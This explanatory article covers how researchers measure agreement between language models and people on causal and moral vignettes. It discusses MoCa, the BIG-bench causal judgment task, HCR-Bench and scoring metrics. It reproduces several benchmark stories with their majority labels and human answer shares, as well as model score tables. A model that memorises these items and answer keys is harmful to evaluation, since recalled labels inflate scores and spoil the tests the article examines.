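# Measuring how far language models agree with people on causal and moral judgments

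## What is compared when a model and people judge the same story

Psychologists who study causal and moral judgment often have people read vignettes, which are short stories usually varied in one or two details, and then answer a question such as who caused an outcome, who deserves blame or whether an act was permissible. During the 2020s researchers began to give the same stories to large language models and report how well the answers match those of people. Some want to know whether a model shares people's intuitions about everyday events, while others want to use models in place of survey participants. Both groups need a measure of agreement, and the available measures can give different results for the same answers.

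*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of stories from 24 cognitive science papers, includes one from a 2008 chapter by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. Lauren and Jane share an office computer that usually crashes when two people log on at once. Company policy reserves it for Lauren in the mornings and for Jane in the afternoons. At nine one morning, Lauren logs on. Jane also logs on, against the policy, and the computer crashes immediately. Of the 25 people whose answers appear in *Causal Stories*, MoCa's online collection, 92% said that Jane caused the crash. In MoCa's mirror version, where the policy gives Jane the morning and Lauren breaks the rule, only 8% said that Jane caused it.

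The two versions are mechanically the same. The crash needed two users, so it depended on Jane as much as on Lauren. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose tested what the rule contributes by giving a close variant of the story to 72 people, who rated their agreement with each causal statement from 1 to 7. The mean was 5.21 for "Jane caused the system to crash" and 2.42 for the same statement about Lauren. When the researchers removed the policy from the story, a new group gave both women a mean of 2.70, well below the neutral point of 4. People were reluctant to call either woman a cause when neither had broken a rule. The three formal theories of causation that the researchers tested imply that both women caused the crash, with or without the policy. A model that applied such a theory faithfully would therefore score poorly on agreement with people, and that score would not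 show whether its reasoning was sound.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and permissibility

A causal judgment is an answer to whether, or how much, a particular event or person caused a particular outcome, such as whether Jane caused the crash. Whether it was permissible for Jane to log on, and how much blame she deserves, are moral judgments. The word "responsible" can express either kind. A person who calls Jane responsible may mean that she deserves blame, or only that her login triggered the crash. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists four things the word can mean: causing something, having an obligation, being capable of moral decisions, and deserving blame. He notes that moral psychologists have almost entirely abandoned it as a measure because of this ambiguity.

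Permissibility judgments also differ from blame judgments. In Malle's scheme, a permissibility judgment applies a norm to an intentional action, often before anyone has acted, and people mostly treat it as all or nothing. Blame varies in degree and concerns something that has already happened.

Measured agreement can depend on whether the question is about wrongness or blame, because people weigh the same facts differently for each. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested this online with eight stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The story's eight versions vary whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will reach it, and whether the hand gets burned. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another group of 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved, both on seven-point scales. The agent's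 belief accounted for 62% of the variability in wrongness ratings and the actual consequence for 3%. For blame, belief accounted for 50% and the consequence for 22%. If Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, the failure therefore reduces how much people blame her more than it reduces how wrong they think her behaviour was. In further experiments in the same paper, judgments of permissibility followed the pattern for wrongness, and judgments of punishment followed the pattern for blame. A recent review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), *Mental states*, likewise reports that the weight people give to mental states varies between wrongness, blame and punishment, and also between social relationships and cultures.

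So a model whose answers depended only on what the agent believed and wanted could closely match people's judgments of wrongness but not their judgments of blame. If a researcher pooled the two questions under "moral judgment", the average would not accurately describe the model's agreement with people on either one.

### Why people give different answers

In one of the moral vignettes that Nie and colleagues used, a teenager is about to set off an explosive charge by accident, and the only way to save a crowd is to drop a cinderblock on his head, which will kill him. When asked whether this is morally permissible, 72% of people said yes and 28% said no. This split is the response distribution. The majority label is the most common answer, here "yes", which is treated as correct. The consensus level is the share of people who gave that answer, here 0.72. For a yes-or-no question, it is always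 at least 0.5.

The 28% may disagree with the rest. Two people can understand the cinderblock story in the same way, think about it with equal care and still differ on whether one may kill a person to save a crowd. This kind of disagreement reappears when someone repeats the survey. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a paper on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, cites growing evidence that differences between annotators are systematic and reproducible rather than random.

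People may also have answered different questions. "Cause" can mean a physical contribution, or it can partly mean "fault", and the surrounding questions can affect which meaning a reader chooses. Livengood and colleagues found an example of this in ratings of the mainframe computer. When participants rated Lauren, Jane and the mainframe together, the statement that the mainframe caused the crash got a mean of 5.24. The mean fell below neutral, to 3.17, when other participants rated the mainframe alone.

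Differences in interpretation can look like mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, found that annotators were roughly nine times as likely to depart from the consensus label on ambiguous items as on clear ones. But when errors were defined by the annotators' own assessment of their answers, ambiguity was associated with fewer errors (an odds ratio of 0.68). The most likely explanation is that people interpreted the ambiguous items differently and stood by their answers.

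Some answers are careless. Cushman excluded anyone who completed a question in under four seconds or reported impossible personal details, such as being five years old with a postgraduate degree. Such filters catch only the obvious cases. Careful people can also vary in their answers. *Variability in causal judgments* asked the same participants to make the same kind of probability judgment repeatedly and found substantial variation within each person, in a pattern that differed by type of inference.

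If each person gives only one yes-or-no answer, researchers cannot tell disagreement between people from uncertainty or mixed opinion within each person. If 72% of people say an act is permissible, those 72% could all be sure that it is, and the other 28% sure that it is not. Or everyone could lean toward calling it permissible, each with about a 72% chance of answering yes on a given day.

### The shape of causal ratings

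Rating scales give more information, and ratings of causation tend to cluster around a few points on the scale. In *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment*, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) asked whether people think of causation as a matter of degree. Someone might hold that lightning was more of a cause of a forest fire than the dry climate was, or that the lightning caused the fire completely and the climate did not cause it at all. They reanalysed data from four earlier studies and found that the ratings had several peaks. Most ratings were categorical even though the scale was continuous, but some were graded. An earlier poster from the same group, *Are causal judgments graded?* by O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, describes three peaks, which were causal, non-causal and intermediate. When every rating was rounded to one of three levels, the rounded values accounted for 92% to 95% of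 the variance in the originals.

Two new experiments in the 2022 paper examined the intermediate answers. In the first, unconfident people tended to give graded ratings and confident people more categorical ones. But in the second, the normality of the event, the causal structure and the number of candidate causes still affected the ratings after accounting for confidence. People choose the middle of the scale when they are unsure, and also when they think a cause is weak. These two reasons are hard to separate completely because confidence also depends on the story. In *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2021) found with 3,020 participants that the normality of an event affects how confident people are in their causal judgments.

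Average ratings can be a misleading target for a model. Suppose half of a group answers 1 and half answers 7, so the mean is 4. If a changed detail in the story then moves one-sixth of the group from 1 to 7, the mean rises to 5, and it looks as if everyone had become slightly more convinced. A model that answers 4 and then 5 matches both averages, even though nobody in the group gave either answer.

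### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a story and a question, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.15, the remaining 0.25 is spread across other tokens that could start the reply, such as "It" or "Jane". Researchers usually discard that remainder and rescale, so the probability of yes becomes 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Nie and colleagues did this wherever they had access to the probabilities.

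To write text, the program must pick a token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how it does so. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the program draws from the model's probabilities as they stand. Lower temperatures favour the leading token and higher ones flatten the differences. Take the model that puts 0.80 on yes and 0.20 on no. At T = 0.5 it will answer yes in about 94% of the runs that produce either word, and at T = 2 in about 67%. As T approaches zero it answers yes practically every time. The model and the story are the same throughout, so a share of yes answers means little unless the temperature comes with it.

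Companies that run chat models often return only text, without the probabilities. A researcher can then ask for a one-word label, or ask the question many times and count the answers. If a model would answer "Yes" 80% of the time, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning has often nearly determined the answer before the model gives it, so the probability of "Yes" in the final word reflects only one line of reasoning. Repeated runs show how often the model's reasoning leads to "Yes".

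Nie and colleagues asked chat models for a label directly and warned readers not to compare the results with those from models whose probabilities they could read. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Hu and Levy, which established that asking a model for its answer is not equivalent to measuring the probabilities directly.

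### Three scores on the same four stories

Once there are answers from both sides, three basic scores are in common use. Exact agreement is the share of questions on which the model's answer equals the human label, usually the majority label. The absolute gap is the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model runs that give an answer, averaged over the stories. The correlation across stories measures whether the model's share of yes answers is high where the human share is high. With pₖ for the human share on story k, qₖ for the model's share, and p̄ and q̄ for their means, it is

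r = Σ(pₖ − p̄)(qₖ − q̄) / √[Σ(pₖ − p̄)² · Σ(qₖ − q̄)²].

It runs from −1 to 1.

The table below uses invented numbers. Each entry for a story is the percentage of yes answers, and a model's label is the answer it gives in most runs.

| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 90 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Story 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Story 3 | 60 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Story 4 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
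| Exact agreement | | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mean absolute gap (points) | | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Correlation | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each model scores better on one measure. Model A gives the majority answer for all four stories, so its exact agreement is perfect. But it gives that answer in every run, so its gaps are 10, 30, 40 and 40 points, an average of 30. Across the four stories, only 70% of individual human answers match Model A's.

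Model B's rate of yes answers is 30 percentage points lower than people's on every story. Because the difference is constant, the stories keep the same order and spacing, and the correlation is exactly 1. On Stories 2 and 3, however, the difference puts the model's rate below 50% while people's is above it, so the model's majority answer is no and people's is yes.

Model C has the smallest gap, half that of the other two, but it responds least to the stories. Its share is 60% or 70% in every story, and its small changes are unrelated to the changes in the human share. It matches three of the four human majority labels because three of them are "Yes", so a program that always printed "Yes" would have the same exact agreement.

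### What a study has to settle

The most consequential choice is whose answers to use as the standard. Many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key, have labels written by their curators. Ying and colleagues gave 30 items from each of nine such benchmarks to 117 people in total. On average, participants' responses agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 72% on a set of moral permissibility questions and 45% on a set about supportive language, where guessing would give 50%. A model with a perfect score on the supportive language set would disagree with most of the human answers. Even labels collected from participants come from a particular group of people in a particular country and language, often a paid online panel.

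The choice of score should depend on its purpose. Exact agreement is adequate for identifying the answer most people would give. A simulated survey has to reproduce the share of people who give each answer, so the average gap between the model's shares and people's matters more. A psychologist who wants to know whether rule-breaking affects the model as it affects people has to look at how the answers change between versions of a story, which neither exact agreement nor the average gap was designed to measure.

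The researcher also gives the model a prompt, the text that accompanies the story. The prompt sets the wording of the question and the answer choices. It determines whether the model gives its own verdict or predicts what people would say, and whether it answers as itself or as a person with stated traits.

Finally, a researcher who runs a model a hundred times has to decide what each run represents. The runs differ from a hundred participants because people bring different histories to the cinderblock story, while the runs all sample from one probability distribution, which the temperature setting can widen or narrow. They may be closer to one person answering the same question a hundred times. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's own distribution, but they cannot show whether that distribution corresponds to anything in a human population.

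## BIG-bench causal judgment: one yes-or-no label per story

BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks for language models, written by 450 authors at 132 institutions. Its causal judgment task has 190 short stories from 30 research papers, each with a yes-or-no question labeled with the majority answer from experiments with people. A model's score is how often its answers exactly match those labels.

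Most published scores come from BIG-Bench Hard, a later subset. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes it as 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. The subset keeps 187 of the causal judgment stories. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, counted 141 questions about causation and 46 about intention, so about a quarter of a model's "causal judgment" score comes from questions about intention. In one of these, a chief executive approves a programme that will harm the environment, saying that he cares only about profit. The label is "Yes", meaning that he harmed the environment intentionally.

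A typical causation question concerns a machine that short-circuits if its black wire and its red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is not. One day both touch it, and the machine short-circuits. The prompt asks how "a typical person" would answer the question "Did the black wire cause the short circuit?", and the label is "No". The story has the same structure as the one about Lauren and Jane's computer, with the black wire in place of the employee who follows the policy.

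### What a majority label does to the score

If 51% of participants say yes and 49% say no, the label is "Yes". If everybody says yes, the label is also "Yes", and both stories count for one point. The consequences are easy to work out. Let mₖ be the consensus level on story k. A person drawn at random from the same population matches the label with probability mₖ, so over n stories that person's expected score is

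(1/n) Σ mₖ.

A perfect simulator of people is a model whose probability of answering yes on each story equals the share of people who say yes. If the program draws one answer per story from those probabilities, the model also matches the label with probability mₖ, so its expected score equals the random person's. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%. Two people drawn at random agree with probability mₖ² + (1 − mₖ)², because they can both give the majority answer or both give the minority one.

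The table works this out for three stories with consensus levels of 0.92, 0.60 and 0.52. The entries are percentages.

| | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random person matches the label | 92 | 60 | 52 | 68 |
| Perfect simulator matches the label | 92 | 60 | 52 | 68 |
| Majority predictor matches the label | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two random people agree | 85 | 52 | 50 | 62 |

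At a temperature of 1, the simulator scores 68% on average, 32 points below the majority predictor, because it reproduces people's disagreement exactly. Lowering the temperature to near zero removes the difference, because the simulator then becomes a majority predictor and scores 100%.

Equal scores can also come from very different mistakes. If two models each miss one of the three stories, both score two out of three against the labels. But the model that misses the 0.52 story still agrees with 67% of individual human answers across the three stories, while the model that misses the 0.92 story agrees with only 40%.

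All of this assumes that the label records the true majority. When opinion is closely divided, the majority in a small group of participants can differ from the majority in the wider population. If 52% of the population would say yes to a story and 25 people answer it, there is a 42% chance that most of them say no. The chance falls to 15% if 60% would say yes, and is negligible at 92%. On stories like these three, a model that always gave the wider population's majority answer would match, on average, only about 81% of labels from groups of 25.

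### The human average of 69.6%

Zhang and colleagues cite an average human score of 69.6% on the task and a best score of 100%, both from the paper that introduced BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute the low average to the labels, because almost nobody can match them consistently by giving their own opinion when a near-even split becomes a single answer.

If the raters resembled the original participants and gave their own verdicts, then by the derivation above, an average score of 69.6% would imply an average consensus level of about 0.70. This estimate is rough because BIG-bench took its human baselines from a team of experts who also checked the tasks. They may have judged these stories differently from the public, and some may have known the experiments.

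The best score, 100%, is harder to explain as one person's own verdicts. If a rater's average chance of matching a label is 0.70 and the answers are independent, the chance of matching 20 labels in a row is at most 0.08%, and the chance of matching all 187 is practically zero. The rater who scored 100% may have answered only a few questions, recognised the studies, or tried to predict the majority answer.

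A score above 69.6% therefore doesn't show that a model has better causal judgment than people. The model may only be better than a single rater at choosing the more popular answer. A score near 69.6% doesn't show that a model answers as people do, either. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where a perfect simulator of human answers would get every label right, assuming the labels are accurate. A model that scores 69% in that setting gives the minority answer on about 58 of the 187 stories. It is close to human opinion if most of those stories divided people, but not if nearly everyone agreed on many of them. We can't tell which is true from the labels alone.

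### Adding rules from psychology

Zhang and colleagues tested six models released in 2023 and 2024, first with the plain question and then with a procedure called HCR-Reasoner (HCR stands for human-like causal reasoning). In this procedure, the model first lists the events in the story, their order and the one in question. It then decides, for each candidate cause, whether the event was necessary for the outcome, whether it was sufficient, whether it was an "actual cause", whether it broke a norm, and whether it was an intentional act with a foreseeable bad result. Finally, a fixed set of rules turns those decisions into a yes or a no, with the model supplying some comparisons of responsibility.

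"Actual cause" here has the technical meaning defined by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw was not necessary, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. But the definition allows other facts to be held as they actually were, including that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact fixed, the bottle would not have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw, unlike Billy's, is an actual cause.

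The rules distinguish four cases:

- If the event was both necessary and sufficient, the answer is yes.
- If it was neither sufficient nor an actual cause, the answer is no.
- If it was sufficient but not necessary, other events could have produced the outcome alone. The earliest of them counts as the cause. If they happened together, the model compares their responsibility, using norms and intentions.
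- If it was an actual cause but not sufficient, the outcome needed several events together. The answer is yes if the event broke a norm or was intentional in the sense above. Otherwise it is yes only if the event was more responsible than every other one, judged by timing.

The short circuit needed both wires, so the last rule applies. The red wire was out of place, which counts as breaking a norm, so the answer for it is yes. The black wire was where it belonged and made contact at the same moment as the red one, so the answer for it is no, which matches the label. The answer would be yes for both wires under a rule based only on whether an event was necessary.

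The table gives the percentage of labels each model matched, averaged over ten runs, with the plain question and with HCR-Reasoner.

| | Causation, plain | Causation, HCR | Intention, plain | Intention, HCR | All, plain | All, HCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3 | 70.1 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 68.8 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
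| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 70.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 62.4 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4 | 62.5 | 74.6 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 75.5 |

The plain scores run from 62% to 69% and the assisted scores from 72% to 76%. GPT-4o matched 85% of the intention labels but only 55% of the causation labels, where guessing would give about 50%. All of its improvement with assistance came on the causation questions. Telling the models to think step by step, without giving them the rules, changed their overall scores by between −4 and +3 points.

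With 187 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 187), or 3.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6.6 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because many of the stories are variants of one another and a model that misjudges one story is likely to misjudge its variants. Most of the plain models are therefore indistinguishable from each other and from the human average.

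Comparing two methods on the same stories is more precise, because easy and hard stories affect both alike. Zhang and colleagues made 18 such comparisons, three for each model, and found HCR-Reasoner significantly better in all of them, or in 16 after a correction for multiple tests. But those 16 results have p-values of about 0.002, the smallest that a two-sided test on ten paired runs can produce (2/2¹⁰). This suggests that the test compared runs rather than stories. If so, the results show that the method reliably wins on these 187 stories, but are weak evidence that it would win on new ones. Qwen2.5-32B's gain of 3.7 points is about seven stories. Even if seven answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a sign test over stories would give a p-value of 0.016, well above the corrected threshold of 0.0028. GPT-4o's gain of about 22 stories is more convincing.

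The result is also somewhat circular. Psychologists wrote many of these stories to show that norms, intentions and timing affect causal judgment, and the rules in HCR-Reasoner summarise their findings. The gains show that the rules fit the kind of story they came from, but not how well they would predict people's judgments of ordinary events, where it may be unclear which norm applies.

### New stories with old labels

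Zhang and colleagues built a larger test, HCR-Bench, with 1,093 items. They started from the 187 stories and removed 54 that were about intention, were duplicates or lacked essential information. In one of the faulty items, Suzy and Billy arrive at work at 9 am, and the question is whether Billy caused the motion detector to go off, but the story never mentions a motion detector. The researchers corrected two more items and wrote 30 new ones by changing which event the question was about. GPT-4o then rewrote 155 of the resulting 163 items six times each, changing the setting, adding or removing details and rearranging the text while keeping the correct answer the same.

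No new group of people was surveyed on the rewritten stories. The original experiments used small changes of wording to shift people's judgments, and the rewrites could shift them too. Some rewrites omit the explicit statement that an outcome needs two events together, and others add an irrelevant event that might look like a cause. Agreement on a story could fall from, say, 90% to 60%, or the majority could reverse, and the label would stay the same.

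The quality checks did not address this. The researchers read 310 of the rewritten stories and found two that lacked essential information. They also ran a program which confirmed that, for every rewritten story, applying HCR-Reasoner's rules to the annotations gave the inherited answer. So a model that fills in the annotations correctly and follows the rules will get the benchmark's answer, even if people would judge the new text differently. HCR-Bench is a reasonable test of whether a model can carry out the procedure, but it is biased towards that procedure when used to compare it with other ways of predicting human judgment.

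Four people attempted a random sample of 100 items and scored 60%, 66%, 68% and 69%, an average of 65.75%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that HCR-Bench is harder than the original task, where people averaged 69.6%. But with 100 items, each person's score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that people agree less about the new stories, or that some of the inherited labels are now wrong. Telling these explanations apart would take dozens of answers to each story rather than four.

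The models' results do not settle the matter either. They scored between 59% and 65% on HCR-Bench with the plain question, and between 65% and 72% with HCR-Reasoner. Four of the six models in the table above did 1 to 4 points worse than on the original causation questions, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o did slightly better. The larger number of items also adds less precision than it seems. For a score near 65%, the margin of error is somewhere between 2.8 points, if all 1,093 items are independent, and 7.3 points, if a model always gets a story and its rewrites all right or all wrong, which leaves 163 items in effect.

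One clear advantage of rewriting is that a model cannot simply recall the original text and its label. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) warns that public test sets may be in models' training data, and cites evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised much of another causal dataset. On the original task, a model that had memorised the labels would score the same as one that could perfectly predict the majority answer. The review also criticises this task and similar ones for making models choose from a short list of answers.

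### A third label for divided opinion

When Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced the causal judgment task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, they used 142 stories from MoCa, each answered by 25 people. They added the label "Ambiguous" for stories where the yes and no shares differed by 20 percentage points or less. They prompted the model to give the majority's answer, or to reply "Ambiguous" if people would split roughly 50–50.

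Gemini 2.0 Flash got 45% of the labels right, compared with 33% for guessing. It missed 44 of the 45 ambiguous stories, 24 of the 49 labelled "No" and 10 of the 48 labelled "Yes". On the 97 stories with a yes or no label, it was right 65% of the time, about the same as the plain models on the older task. Almost all the additional errors came from the ambiguous stories, on which people disagreed. With majority labels, those stories would have been scored as ordinary yes-or-no questions.

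A third label restores only part of the lost information, and it adds a new sharp cutoff. In one story, a motion detector goes off if at least one person is in the room, and Billy and Suzy arrive together, as their boss had told them to. Fifteen people said Billy caused it to go off and ten said he did not, so the label changed from "Yes" to "Ambiguous". If one more person had said yes, the label would have stayed "Yes". A model that correctly predicted a 60–40 split might also not classify it as roughly 50–50.

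Gemini's answer for this story, "Ambiguous", matched the label, but the model had not estimated how people would divide. It wrote that the detector would have gone off without Billy, so one could not definitively say that he caused it.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had no advantage here in early 2025. On the full replacement task, which adds 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes, GPT-4o scored 54.0%, DeepSeek R1 54.5% and o3-mini 54.0%. On a counting task in the same benchmark, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o 6.5%.

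Few scores are available for the strongest 2026 models on the original task. Kazemi and colleagues note that BIG-Bench Hard had been disappearing from developers' reports because leading models were already scoring above 90% on it overall. A model could reach that average with a much lower score on causal judgment, since 70% there and 92% on each of the other 22 tasks would average 91%. *LADDER* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on ten tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, but it used only 15 questions per task, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 23 points either way. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) gives full results for two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, which scored 55% to 62% on causal judgment under several training methods. For Qwen2.5-3B, the best method got five more stories right than the worst.

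### Asking people again

Ying and colleagues collected new human answers for nine benchmarks. Seven came from BIG-bench, but causal judgment was not among them. Their participants matched the labels 69.7% of the time overall, which is almost the same as the human average on causal judgment, but the two figures mean different things. If a yes-or-no label is the majority answer of a group, members of that group must match it at least half the time on average. The labels that Ying and colleagues checked did not have to be majority answers. On the questions about supportive language, participants matched the labels 45% of the time, which is hard to explain by disagreement alone and suggests that many of the labels were not what most people would say. The 72% match on moral permissibility could reflect divided opinion, labels that most people reject, or both.

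The study's answer format helps to distinguish these. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each answer option and separately rated their confidence. The benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive. Across the nine benchmarks, many ratings fell in the middle of the scale, and people were often highly confident in them.

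Ying and colleagues therefore argue that a test of whether a model is human-like should compare its answers with the distribution of human answers. They say a test of human-level ability is different, because the aim is to get the right answer and copying people's errors may be a fault. For questions with no independent right answer, such as whether an act is permissible, they think scoring against one fixed label is misguided.

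They suggest measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for human shares pᵢ and model shares qᵢ is

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the model's and people's shares of each answer are identical, and infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people gave. On a story with a 60–40 split, a perfect simulator has a divergence of zero, while a model that always gives the majority answer has an infinite one. Under majority labels, the simulator scored lower, with 60% against the majority predictor's 100%. They also suggest the Wasserstein distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the absolute difference between the model's and people's shares of "yes" answers.

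The paper's five recommendations are to collect labels from people, compare distributions, record how certain or graded each person's judgment is, base tasks on an explicit theory of the ability in question, and use richer situations, including ambiguous ones. Ying and colleagues add that a model of a population should be able to represent consistent individuals within it. A set of answers can have the right overall shares and still fail this test if no real person would give that combination.

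### When one label is enough

Single labels have mainly practical advantages. They are free to reuse, a short program can score answers against them, and they work for models that return only text. Because the 187 labels have stayed fixed, researchers can use them to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Distributions require many more human answers. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these takes time and money, and that the online panels that make it feasible can introduce sampling biases.

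Their own study illustrates the problem, with 2,685 trials spread over 270 items, or about ten people per item. That is enough to estimate an average over a benchmark, but the share of yes answers to a single question would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points takes about 84 people per story, or some 15,700 answers for the 187 causal judgment stories. At one minute per answer and the $15 an hour that Ying and colleagues paid, those answers would cost about $3,900. The same precision for HCR-Bench would cost about $23,000. These sums are manageable for a benchmark that many laboratories use, but not for every new dataset.

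Where people largely agree, the additional answers would change little. If the consensus level were 0.95 on every story, a random person and a perfect simulator would each score 95% against the labels, only 5 points below a perfect majority predictor. At an average consensus of 0.70, the difference is 30 points. A researcher who publishes the share of people who gave each answer alongside the labels can keep the simple score for stories on which people agree and use a distributional score for the rest. Many of the original experiments collected those shares, so some stories would need no new participants.

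## MoCa: comparing models with the split of 25 people's answers

MoCa records the shares of people who answered yes and no to each story, not just the majority answer. Nie and colleagues had submitted an earlier version of the dataset to BIG-bench. For MoCa, they transcribed 144 causal stories from 20 papers and 62 moral stories from 4 others. In September 2022, they collected 25 new yes-or-no answers to each story, 5,150 in all, from participants on Prolific, an online survey panel. The participants lived in the US or the UK, spoke English as their first language, and judged five or six stories each. The answers cost about $2,500, or 49 cents each.

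A story's label is "Yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "No" if fewer than 40% did, and "Ambiguous" otherwise. With 25 answers, the label is "Yes" for 16 or more yes answers and "No" for 9 or fewer.

| | Yes | Ambiguous | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal stories | 48 | 46 | 50 | 144 |
| Moral stories | 23 | 29 | 10 | 62 |

The causal labels are balanced because the researchers looked for pairs of story versions where the original experiments had found a clear difference. They took every moral story in their four source papers, and people were divided on nearly half.

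### Four ways to score the same answers

All four scores need a probability of yes from the model, but the chat models returned only text. The researchers drew ten answers to a few stories at a high temperature and got the same answer every time, so they took one answer per story and gave it a probability of 1. The prompt also allowed "not sure", which they recorded as 0.5. MoCa therefore compares a split among 25 people with a single reply from each chat model.

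Three-way agreement is the share of stories on which the model and people get the same label, using the same cutoffs for both. MoCa calls it agreement rather than accuracy to avoid implying that a higher score is necessarily better. The cutoffs can produce odd results. The labels differ when 60% of people say yes and the model's probability of yes is 62%, but match when the figures are 64% and 98%.

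Mean absolute error is the mean absolute gap between the model's probability of yes and people's share. Cross-entropy also compares the two, but it penalises misplaced confidence more heavily. For a human share p and a model probability q, it is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

The table applies these scores to the cinderblock story, where people's share of yes was 0.72. The model probabilities are invented.

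| Model's probability of yes | Label | Matches people's label | Absolute gap | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Yes | Yes | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | Ambiguous | No | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 1.30 |

A model that is almost certain of yes gets the label right but has the worst gap and cross-entropy. Even a model that matches people's split exactly has a cross-entropy of 0.59, because the minimum depends on how divided people are. If a model gave yes a probability of exactly 1, its cross-entropy would be infinite whenever anyone had said no. The published values for chat models are finite, so the calculation must have limited the penalty somehow.

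The area under the curve, or AUC, is the share of pairs of one "Yes" story and one "No" story in which the model gives the "Yes" story a higher probability of yes. Ties count as half, and the ambiguous stories are left out. There are 48 × 50 = 2,400 such pairs among the causal stories and 23 × 10 = 230 among the moral ones. A model that ignores the story scores 0.5, and a perfect ordering scores 1. Like a correlation, the AUC does not depend on how high the model's probabilities are overall. A model that gave every "Yes" story a probability of 0.9 and every "No" story 0.8 would score 1, even though it leaned towards yes on all of them.

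If a model answers every story with a plain yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of "Yes" stories it gets right and the share of "No" stories it gets right.

### The 2023 results

Nie and colleagues ran these models in April and October 2023. The table shows three-way agreement in percent, the AUC and the mean gap. The last row is for a program that gives every story a 50% probability of "yes".

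| | Causal agreement | Causal AUC | Causal gap | Moral agreement | Moral AUC | Moral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 32.3 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| text-davinci-003 | 41.3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 20.2 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Claude v1 | 36.1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 37.1 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.4 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 40.3 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 43.1 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 41.9 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
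| Always 50% | 31.9 | 0.50 | about 0.20 | 46.8 | 0.50 | about 0.16 |

GPT-4 agreed with people more than any other model in the paper on both sets. Its AUC of 0.61 on the causal stories means that it gave the same answer as most people only about six times in ten, even where people clearly favoured one answer.

The two text-davinci models show why one score is not enough. OpenAI made text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002 by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers during training. On the moral stories, agreement fell from 32.3% to 20.2% and cross-entropy rose from 0.74 to 2.61, but the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.61. The newer model ranked the clear stories nearly as well, so most of the change was probably in how extreme its probabilities were.

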